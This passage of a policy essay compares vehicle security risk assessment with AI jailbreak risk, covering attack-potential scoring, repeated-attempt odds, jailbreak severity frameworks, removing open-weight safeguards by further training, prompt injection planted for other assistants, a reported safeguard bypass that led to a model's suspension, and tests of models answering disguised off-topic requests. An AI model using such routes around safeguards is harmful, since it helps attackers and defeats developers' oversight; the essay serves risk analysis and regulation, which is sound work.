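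Engineers then combine feasibility with the impact on road users, which is rated "major" here because a driver could crash in the dark. This gives a risk of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), the decision to reduce, share, avoid or accept a risk depends mainly on these two ratings. A maker that rates feasibility too low can therefore leave a serious weakness unaddressed.

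### A sign and a jailbreak on the same scale

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied the attack-potential method to attacks on vehicle cameras, which shows that engineers can use it for deceived sensors as well as computer intrusions. Nothing in the method's five factors prevents engineers from using it for a chatbot too. The ratings below use illustrative inputs for two sign attacks and three jailbreaks, all with standard equipment.

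| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert prints a published sign pattern and tests it for three weeks | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 11 | High |
| An expert spends five months adapting a pattern to one car model | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 24 | Low |
| An expert finds a jailbreak in a week | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | High |
| Several experts find a jailbreak in five months | 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 25 | Very low |
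| A layman copies a jailbreak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |

The rating of the sign attack depends heavily on how long the work takes. Published patterns mostly failed when researchers tried them on four real cars, so five months may be more realistic than three weeks for many models. But the point values are partly arbitrary. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists those in ISO/IEC 18045, a general standard for evaluating IT security, which gives 10 points instead of 17 for work that takes up to six months. That change alone lowers the five-month sign attack from 24 points to 17 and raises its feasibility from low to medium.

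The scale is also too coarse for most jailbreaks, because engineers designed it for products in which a serious attack may take months. Its high band covers 14 possible totals, from a copied prompt that takes no effort to three weeks of expert work. AISI found that the time needed for a biological misuse jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but this increase doesn't change the score because both times are under a day.

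A larger problem is that the first attacker's effort is a poor guide to the second's. The five-month jailbreak starts with a score of 25, which means very low feasibility. If one of the experts posts it, a layman can use it the same day, and the score falls to 0. The method partly allows for this. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that assessors rate elapsed time against what experts know at the time of the rating, and in its examples a change in that knowledge moves the points for time and expertise by up to 16. Someone who learns of the publication can therefore rate the attack again. If the experts share the prompt privately, though, the developer would not know to do so.

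Publishing an attack on a road sign matters less than publishing a jailbreak. The pattern is as easy to copy as a prompt, but whoever copies it still has to print it, find a suitable sign and put the pattern on it without getting caught. Attacking another sign takes another trip, whereas a jailbreak can be reused by pasting it again.

The five factors in the vehicle standard's score also omit the attacker's motivation and fear of arrest or other punishment. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) quotes an older definition of attack potential, from the security standard ISO/IEC 15408, that includes motivation along with expertise and resources. A person who moves a stop sign with a spanner would score about 1, for easy access, but few people do it, because they would gain little, could kill someone and might be seen. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity may risk only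 a suspended account.

The score measures only how easy an attack is, so it isn't enough to justify rating jailbreaks much higher than sign attacks. The average jailbreak probably does little harm, since most people who try one don't want to build a weapon. A fair comparison needs to include the attacker's aim as well as effort, and developers know little about their users' aims.

### A thousand attempts

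Attackers can also fail many times before they succeed. As with the five tries in AISI's early tests, if each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000,

*P* = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

So a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts would probably fail against someone who tries a thousand times. Some models' safeguards fail more than 0.1% of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

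The assumption of independence is often wrong, however. Suppose that a safeguard fails with a probability of 0.01 per attempt on one topic in ten, and never fails on the other nine. The average probability is still 0.001. But an attacker who needs one particular topic has only about a 10% chance of success after 1,000 attempts, because the safeguard probably never fails on that topic. The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the 500th attempt than on the first.

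A test by the non-profit FAR.AI shows how much skill can change *p*. The group ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, or about one for every 16 attacks, while the expert-guided ones produced 385, or about three for every four. Neither kind produced any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

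FAR.AI also reported the results in dollars, which are easier to fit into an attacker model than a success rate. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted, the search ended without success at $14,200, so the cost is above that. These figures apply to one toolkit of mostly public techniques, and a better-equipped attacker might spend less. They also suggest that an attacker who fails against one company's model would do better to try another company's than to keep going.

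Attacking a hosted model takes little effort, but the developer can record the attempts and limit them. Suppose a developer suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests. If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, the attacker has about a 2% chance of success per account and needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. When *p* is small, the chance of success in *n* attempts depends almost entirely on the product *np*. Cutting the number of attempts to a tenth therefore protects about as well as making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. This gives developers a good reason to invest in monitoring, although in GAO's covert test the only suspension came after the investigators had finished.

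The same arithmetic applies to a road sign, where the attacker puts up one sticker and every passing car is another attempt. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent 0.1% chance of misreading the sign, there would again be a 63% chance that at least one did. But cars of the same model use the same network, so they will tend to read the sign alike. The sticker also stays in public view. To try a different pattern, the attacker has to go back to the sign or practise elsewhere with a suitable car.

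### The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

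- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards.
- **Capability scope** measures how widely the jailbreak works. A 0 means one specific action or target, and a 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without any redesign.
- **Ease of deployment** measures how much work remains for the user. A 0 means that a highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model, and a 3 means that a novice can run an automated attack with little effort.
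- **Ease of discovery** measures how hard the technique is to find. A 0 calls for a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and a 3 means that anyone can look it up.

The first two scores represent severity and the other two likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. A developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but through its ordinary policies and security procedures.

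This framework accounts for copied attacks better than attack potential does. If someone publishes a jailbreak that only a well-funded team could have found, its score for ease of discovery can rise from 0 to 3. A separate score, ease of deployment, covers the work left for someone who already has the technique. The vehicle method combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it, which makes more sense when an attacker has to go back to the roadside for each use.

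A common scale could also settle arguments between researchers and developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave has had this experience despite unusually good contacts as the leader of FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. A shared score would give both sides the same criteria for judging severity, though it wouldn't oblige a company to act.

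Anthropic had proposed a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July 2026, with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It explained the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. In Anthropic's version, assessors may raise the calculated level if it understates the danger but may never lower it, which limits a company's ability to downplay an embarrassing finding. Tom's Hardware noted that the two documents are very similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's.

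The moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because an attacker who can rent a tool to flood a website with traffic gains nothing by tricking a chatbot into doing it. But the baseline includes other AI models with weaker safeguards, so a jailbreak can score lower because a competitor's product is easier to break. If every developer became equally careless, many jailbreaks would score zero for capability gain even though attackers would be better off than before. The framework can rank jailbreaks at a given time, but falling scores over the years wouldn't prove that models had become safer.

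It also rates a jailbreak only after someone has found one, so it can't replace the testing that measures how long a safeguard holds. It doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons, and none of the four scores counts how many models a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a competing scale from a security vendor, includes this as the "blast radius", on the reasoning that a technique that works on ten models is far more dangerous than one that works on a single model.

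The Forum advises against relying on the first version of the framework yet. Business Standard reports that the Forum will try it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Regulators could usefully borrow the framework's distinction between finding a jailbreak and using it, but writing the scores into law would be premature.

### The Jeep hack

Most attacks on cars, unlike attacks on chatbots, require the attacker to be near the target, but some can be carried out remotely. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile connection of its entertainment system. From miles away, they disabled the transmission while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to take part, was driving on a motorway. Like the attacker in the headlamp example, they sent commands to the car's internal systems rather than deceiving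 its sensors.

The Jeep hack would have received a very low feasibility rating before anyone did it. If the work took several experts more than six months and required some restricted information, the attack-potential score would be 19 + 8 + 3 + 0 = 30, before any points for equipment. But many cars shared the weakness, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The score measures how much effort an attack takes, not how many vehicles it can affect. The impact rating could account for the number of vehicles, but the headlamp example rates the harm from a single incident.

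The Jeep hack belongs with the online attacks because the attacker could have been in another country, tried again after a failure, and shared the method with others. Dantas and colleagues cite it as proof that attackers no longer have to be physically close to a vehicle. A car with a mobile connection therefore needs a separate attacker model for that connection, even if the model for its camera still describes someone standing by the road.

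The driver was the victim of the Jeep's flaw, as with defects in other cars. Owners therefore wanted the flaw repaired, but people who use a jailbreak want it to keep working.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so people can run the models on their own computers. An attacker who does this controls the whole system. The developer has no account to suspend and no record of failed attempts, so *n* is unlimited and private. The attacker can also skip the search for a jailbreak and train the model further until it stops refusing.

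Carmakers have always faced attackers who own a copy of the product. Miller and Valasek practised on their own Jeep, and anyone planning a sign attack can rent a car and test patterns on it. But someone who has learned to control their own car still has to reach another person's car before they can hurt anyone in it, whereas someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded open-weight model may already have what they wanted.

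Prompt injection against open-weight models is closer to the vehicle case. An attacker can practise on a private copy until a hidden instruction works every time, then plant it where other people's assistants will read it. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. Zico Kolter, the company's chief scientist, pointed out that a business hosting such a model needs it to behave reasonably by default. That business is a potential victim, like the owner of a Jeep, so it has good reason to add its own filters.

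Attackers can also practise on open models to prepare attacks on closed ones. Sign patterns developed on public networks rarely worked on real cars, but the universal attacks cited by Williams-King and colleagues suggest that attackers might do better against language models. The same paper reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, thinks researchers working on image classifiers may have set themselves a problem "too difficult to solve" by giving attackers full access to the network. He also thinks that securing language models may be harder still.

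Users have full access to an open-weight model once it is released, whereas for most cars and hosted chatbots full access is an assumption that researchers make. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't base a safety claim on filters that a user can delete. The claim would have to rely on what the model is unable to do, for instance because the developer left dangerous material out of the training data. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model lacks, although an attacker who has the missing material could add it by further training.

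## Size of harm and the means of repair

An attack on a car's sensors and a jailbreak can take the same effort but do very different amounts of harm. When a car misses a stop sign, the people at risk are in the car or near the junction, and any injury happens at once. Police and insurers record a crash even if nobody works out why the car misread the sign. A jailbreak injures nobody by itself, because the attacker still has to make a weapon or break into a network. That may happen months later and in another country, and investigators may never learn that a chatbot helped.

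### A baseline for tolerable risk

Regulators can compare automated cars with human drivers. According to the International Transport Forum's figures, Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death. If an automated fleet had one death per 100 million miles, and attackers caused one in ten of those deaths, the fleet would still be safer than human drivers. A regulator might still ask for better protection against attacks, since carmakers could prevent some of them cheaply.

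For a jailbreak, the baseline is what the attacker could have done without the model. Let *p*₀ be the yearly probability of a certain attack without the model, *p*₁ the probability with it, and *H* the number of people the attack would kill. If the model makes the attack more likely but no larger, it adds

Δ*L* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H*

expected deaths a year. Researchers call the added danger marginal risk. A recipe that anyone can find in a library adds almost nothing, however alarming it looks in a chat window. The solution to an obscure laboratory problem could add a lot.

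This baseline moves as other models improve. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable. If each of ten releases made an attack 5% more likely than the one before, the total increase would be 63%. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. Comparing automated cars with human drivers rather than with last year's automated cars has the same advantage.

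### How much current models add

The evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons is strongest for knowledge. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, so researchers have run trials on harmless tasks that resemble part of the work, comparing people who use a model with a control group that has only the internet. One trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. Laws and treaties restrict more realistic experiments, so it is unclear whether the danger is greater or smaller than the existing trials suggest.

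Developers have become more worried in their assessments. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the cyber and biology abilities of models in this class posed "a substantial risk of uplift". Uplift means help beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also sells them, and a warning about a model's power also advertises it. The quoted phrase also gives no probability to put into the formula.

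There is more real-world evidence on cyberattacks. In a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous real-world attack, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

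The evidence that AI models can help attackers is much better than the evidence on how much net harm they have caused. Ransomware attacks and data theft have increased, but Bengio and colleagues think AI has played a limited part, and some of the recorded rise may come from better detection. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Rare and very large losses

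Two dangers can have the same expected loss and still need different rules. Suppose that altered road signs cause 200 crashes a year, and one crash in 20 kills someone. That is ten deaths a year. Now suppose that a jailbroken model raises the yearly probability of a biological attack from 2 to 3 in 10,000, and that the attack would kill 100,000 people. The model also adds

(0.0003 − 0.0002) × 100,000 = 10

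expected deaths a year.

Regulators can learn about the signs from experience. Deaths would start to appear within months, and if investigators recognised the cause, authorities could order repairs before many more people died. Experience is almost useless for the biological attack, because the chance of ten years without one is about 99.7% with the model and 99.8% without it. A decade without an attack would therefore not show whether the model had increased the risk.

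Lawsuits also work less well against the rare danger. At an assumed €5 million per death, the signs would cost €50 million a year, which large carmakers could pay. The biological attack would cost €500 billion. A developer worth €50 billion could pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the attack. These differences justify testing a model's safeguards before release, even if authorities let cars onto the road and then monitor accident figures. Cars would need the stricter standard too if a flaw let someone disable the brakes of a million of them at once.

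One objection is that such estimates are too speculative to regulate on. Every figure in the example is invented. If the model raised the yearly probability by one in a million, it would add 0.1 expected deaths a year, while an increase of one in a thousand would add 100. A regulator free to choose any figure in that range could justify almost any rule. Strict rules also cause harm, because a model that refuses questions about software flaws is less useful to the people who repair them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

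The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a test. Even at 0.1 deaths a year, the expected loss is €500,000 a year. A test by three experts, assumed to cost €90,000 for one kind of harm, would be worth its price if it led to repairs that cut that loss by about a fifth, ignoring the cost of the repairs. A ban should require better evidence of danger, because taking a popular model away from its users is a far greater loss than the price of a test.

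### Repairing a car and a hosted model

When a car has a safety defect, the maker recalls it and repairs it without charge. Owners may have to visit a workshop, and some never do, whereas remote updates are faster. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the new software over the air. After the Jeep hack, Fiat Chrysler posted owners USB sticks with an update, and the mobile network operator blocked the route the researchers had used.

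A developer can loosen a hosted model's safeguards for everyone at once, as well as tighten them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change helped people asking about their lab results, but it also made a robustness test from June a poor guide to the product people used in September.

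Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further misuse of it, much as taking a car off the road prevents it from crashing again. But attackers keep the answers they have already saved.

### Why Claude Fable 5 was offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

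The withdrawal of Fable 5 took less than five hours. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute when his access ended at 9:59 pm.

The cause seems to have been a reported failure of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. This explanation comes mainly from Anthropic, because the government's letter gave no details of the government's concern.

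Anthropic argued that the bypass had given users nothing new, because every model it tested, including its small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

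The government had some reason to be cautious. Fable 5 was three days old, officials may not have known how far the bypass reached, and they could reverse a suspension but not an attack. But Anthropic objected that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, and it is probably right. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but Anthropic says narrower ones work against every safeguard in the industry.

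Using export controls made matters worse, because they restrict who may receive a technology, and the bypass would have worked equally well for an American. A vehicle recall at least deals with the defect, and NHTSA normally investigates and hears from the manufacturer before ordering one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Because a hosted model is easy to switch off, officials can act before anyone has checked how serious the problem is. A rule could let them order a short suspension immediately but require them to show evidence within days to extend it.

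### Weights that nobody can recall

If a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), no order can retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Websites that host the weights can remove them, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep running it or pass it on. The developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore want the main decision made before release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It sorts models into three zones:

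- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 went through such stages. Security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, then more users got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally the company published the weights.

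Under this framework, developers have to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training. Training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's tendency to refuse. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Modifying the largest models takes computers that are too expensive for most people, but one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. An ability that is tolerable behind a developer's filters may therefore be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model.

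Open weights also have benefits that a recall power would threaten. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, researchers can examine a model directly, and defenders can adapt it to their own networks. Releasing a model's weights may add little danger if similar models are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. It reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biology, and that other companies' open-weight models did about as well.

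The same paper cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Withdrawing a hosted model may therefore keep an ability from attackers only until someone publishes a model with the same ability. That delay is still useful because it gives software companies time to repair flaws and laboratories that make DNA to order time to start checking for dangerous sequences. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, so they are also most of what can be done once a dangerous model is in circulation.

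### Reporting and joint response

Manufacturers report yearly to vehicle authorities on attacks under Regulation 155, and in 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Carmakers also exchange information about threats through Auto-ISAC, which the industry founded in 2015. These channels work better for break-ins and crashes than for altered signs.

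AI developers now have legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents in the EU and California. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch for reports day and night. Reporting an incident does not determine who should act next. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Each company would pay for its own preparations but everyone would benefit, so companies prepare too little.

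Other fields have solved parts of this problem. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a similar arrangement for AI, called a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating when they would act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

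Such a registry could have caught a problem with the Fable 5 suspension. If the government had filed a plan to bar foreign users after a serious jailbreak, Anthropic could have pointed out beforehand that it had no way to tell which users were foreign. The two could then have agreed on a narrower first step, such as blocking requests to find software flaws.

Mengesha accepts that this would be harder for AI than for nuclear accidents, because AI incidents have no clear categories and there may be little time to learn from early ones. Companies also like to keep their options open, which a detailed plan makes harder. The proposal is untested, and a firm could file an impressive plan that it never rehearsed, though drills would expose some of that. For open-weight models, the drills would have to include the websites that host them and the companies that rent out computing power, because the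 original developer can do little alone after release.

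## Limiting a robustness claim to stated operating conditions

A carmaker can make a safety claim less likely to be wrong by limiting it to stated conditions. It can say that a car drives itself safely on certain roads, below a certain speed and in certain weather, and leave the driver in charge otherwise. Some researchers want AI developers to limit their claims in a similar way. But roads and weather can't define the limits of a general-purpose model, and its users can take it outside any limits its developer had in mind.

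### What an operational design domain does

These limits make up the car's operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023).

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include rain, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. ISO asks for objective boundaries, so "less than 5 mm of rain an hour" would be a better limit than "light rain".

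The place where a car will drive may not match its ODD. ISO calls the real conditions there the target operational domain. If a city gets snow for two weeks a year and the maker did not design the car for snow, the car must recognise the snow and fall back on a safe manoeuvre. Guidance from the University of York breaks the resulting safety claim into three parts:

1. The car drives safely while the conditions hold.
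2. It detects when they no longer hold.
3. It then reaches a safe state, by handing control to a driver or by minimising the risk itself, for instance by stopping.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits automated lane keeping to stated operating conditions. A driver may use the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text, in force from January 2021, also capped the speed at 60 km/h. An amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h in January 2023. A United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the Regulation.

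Each limit makes it easier to prove that the car is safe. The barrier makes head-on collisions unlikely, and the ban on pedestrians means people rarely step into the road. The speed cap gives the car more time to react. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car needs about 4.7 times the distance to brake from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. A maker that raises the cap therefore needs new evidence, even if the car has an excellent record in traffic jams.

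The Regulation also covers the other two parts of the York claim. The car has to lower its own maximum speed when its sensors can't see far enough. It asks the driver to take over before a motorway exit, or when it meets roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. Within these narrow conditions, the Regulation sets the demanding standard that the active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

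### A failure rate within the limits

With an ODD in place, a maker can make a claim that others can check:

*Within conditions D, harmful failures occur at a rate below r.*

Driving without a failure is evidence for this claim. If failures happen independently at a constant rate, the rule for testers who find no jailbreak also applies, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* hours without a failure is about 3/*n*. After 30,000 such hours, the maker can claim a rate below one failure per 10,000 hours. A single failure in those 30,000 hours would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or one per 6,300 hours.

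The test hours must represent D, with rain, darkness and heavy traffic in the same proportions as in real use. Even then, the bound applies only to the average failure rate across D. If 1% of driving within D takes place in heavy rain at night, only 300 of the 30,000 test hours cover those conditions. Those 300 hours alone support only a claim of at most one failure per 100 hours, so the maker's overall figure would be of little use to a driver who always commutes on wet nights.

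### Why the bound fails under attack

An attacker makes this problem much worse. Testing estimates an average, but an attacker can look for the worst situation inside D and create it. For example, a certain pattern of black and white patches on a speed limit sign might appear by accident once in a billion hours of driving. Testing for 30,000 hours would almost certainly miss it, but someone who has computed the pattern can print it in an afternoon.

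This can work while the car stays within its ODD. Suppose someone sticks the pattern on a motorway sign on a dry morning. The barrier is still there, no pedestrians are about, and the car is travelling below 130 km/h. Every stated condition holds, so nothing triggers a request for the driver to take over.

A few attacks are enough to make the claimed rate wrong. Suppose that a car fails once per 10,000 hours in ordinary driving and once an hour under attack. If attackers are active during one hour in a thousand, the overall rate is

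0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011,

or 11 failures per 10,000 hours. That is eleven times the tested rate, although the car and its ODD are the same. The maker can't find the share of hours under attack on a test track, because it depends on what other people decide to do.

Data from cars on the road would include any attacks that had taken place, so a large fleet's record provides some evidence about attacks at their present frequency. But that frequency can change suddenly if someone publishes a new attack method.

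If a maker added "no deceptive signs" to the ODD, the claim would be true but of little use, because the car could not meet the second part of the York claim. A car can measure rain and compare it with a limit, but if it could reliably tell that a sign was deceptive, the attack would already have failed. ISO's main groups of conditions also have no heading for attackers. Its definition of a traffic agent covers anyone who uses the road or the spaces beside it, which seems to include a person on the verge with a laser, but only as another road user.

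Better descriptions of the ordinary conditions don't solve this. Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center point out that any ODD is only an approximation of the real world, and that experts struggle to write down how conditions interact. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), they therefore derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition *i* gives a new condition *x* a score *αᵢ*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The method combines the scores as

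*α*(*x*) = 1 − Π(1 − *αᵢ*(*x*)).

If two recorded conditions give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if its total reaches a set threshold. This scoring could help catch an unusual combination of wind, speed and visibility. But if the data describe only the weather, the road and the speed, a motorway with an altered sign gets the same score as the same motorway with the sign intact.

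### Khlaaf's case for an ODD for each use

Khlaaf, who separates safety from security by the direction of harm, proposed in 2023 that AI systems in general should have ODDs. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk of a hazard depends on its probability and severity.
2. Both depend on where and how people use the system. A wrong answer matters more in a hospital than in a video game.
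3. A general model has no stated operating envelope and a vast number of possible uses, so nobody can assess all of its risks.
4. Established safety practice doesn't attempt this. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no standard assessment for vehicles of every kind.
5. Developers and users should therefore define an ODD for each intended use and carry out a separate risk assessment for it.

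Her ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" or attack surface, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money. Assessors look for hazards in each combination of these. One of her examples is a program that classifies skin cancer from photographs. The application is human health, the vector is the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. This combination points to the hazard that the program may call a cancer benign on darker skin because the training data contained too few examples. A general image recognition benchmark could easily miss this hazard.

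The second premise is sound for accidents, as the skin cancer example shows. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), at the Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis in Germany, reached a similar view in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. They call it "practically impossible" to give a foundation model (a general model that others build on) the kind of systematic input description that an ODD gives a car. They recommend setting and testing requirements for the finished application. In their example, software that recognises people for a self-driving car needs to be far more reliable than software that recommends purchases in an online shop.

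The third premise is too strong if it covers every kind of risk. Nobody can list everything that could go wrong when millions of people use a chatbot, but testers can check whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. The answer matters equally whether the chatbot was sold for homework or for customer service. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) allow a safety case to cover open-ended use by a large public, which is possible because they consider only catastrophic risks and so have a short list of hazards.

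The comparison with aircraft is incomplete because an airliner's wings, fuel tank and maximum speed restrict what anyone can do with it. A customer service chatbot may run on a model that can also write malware, and often only a written instruction limits it to customer service. An ODD for customer service describes what the company wants the chatbot to do, but doesn't change what the model can do.

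Khlaaf could reply that misuse is another hazard for each assessment to include, and it fits within her attack surface category. Her basic list of people has no entry for a hostile user, but she invites others to extend it. The larger difficulty is that if a thousand companies build assistants on one model, each would have to assess the same risk of misuse involving nerve agents, and most would lack the chemists and the access to do so properly. It would make more sense for the model's developer to assess severe misuse once, and for each company to assess the hazards that its own use creates.

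Even a complete assessment of this kind would not provide *r*. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of her proposal because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Assessors can use her ODD to decide where to look for failures, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

### Models that accept out-of-scope requests

A stated use limits risk only if the product refuses other uses. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. They gave each model instructions to act as one of 21 assistants, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler. The instructions set out what the assistant should answer, what it should refuse, and how to resist attempts to override them.

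The researchers then sent each assistant legitimate questions, plainly off-topic questions from a set of 3,351 exam questions, and versions of those same exam questions that another language model had rewritten to sound on topic. For example, an algebra problem put to the medical scheduler might become a question about fitting appointments into a week. The table shows some of the results in English.

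| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

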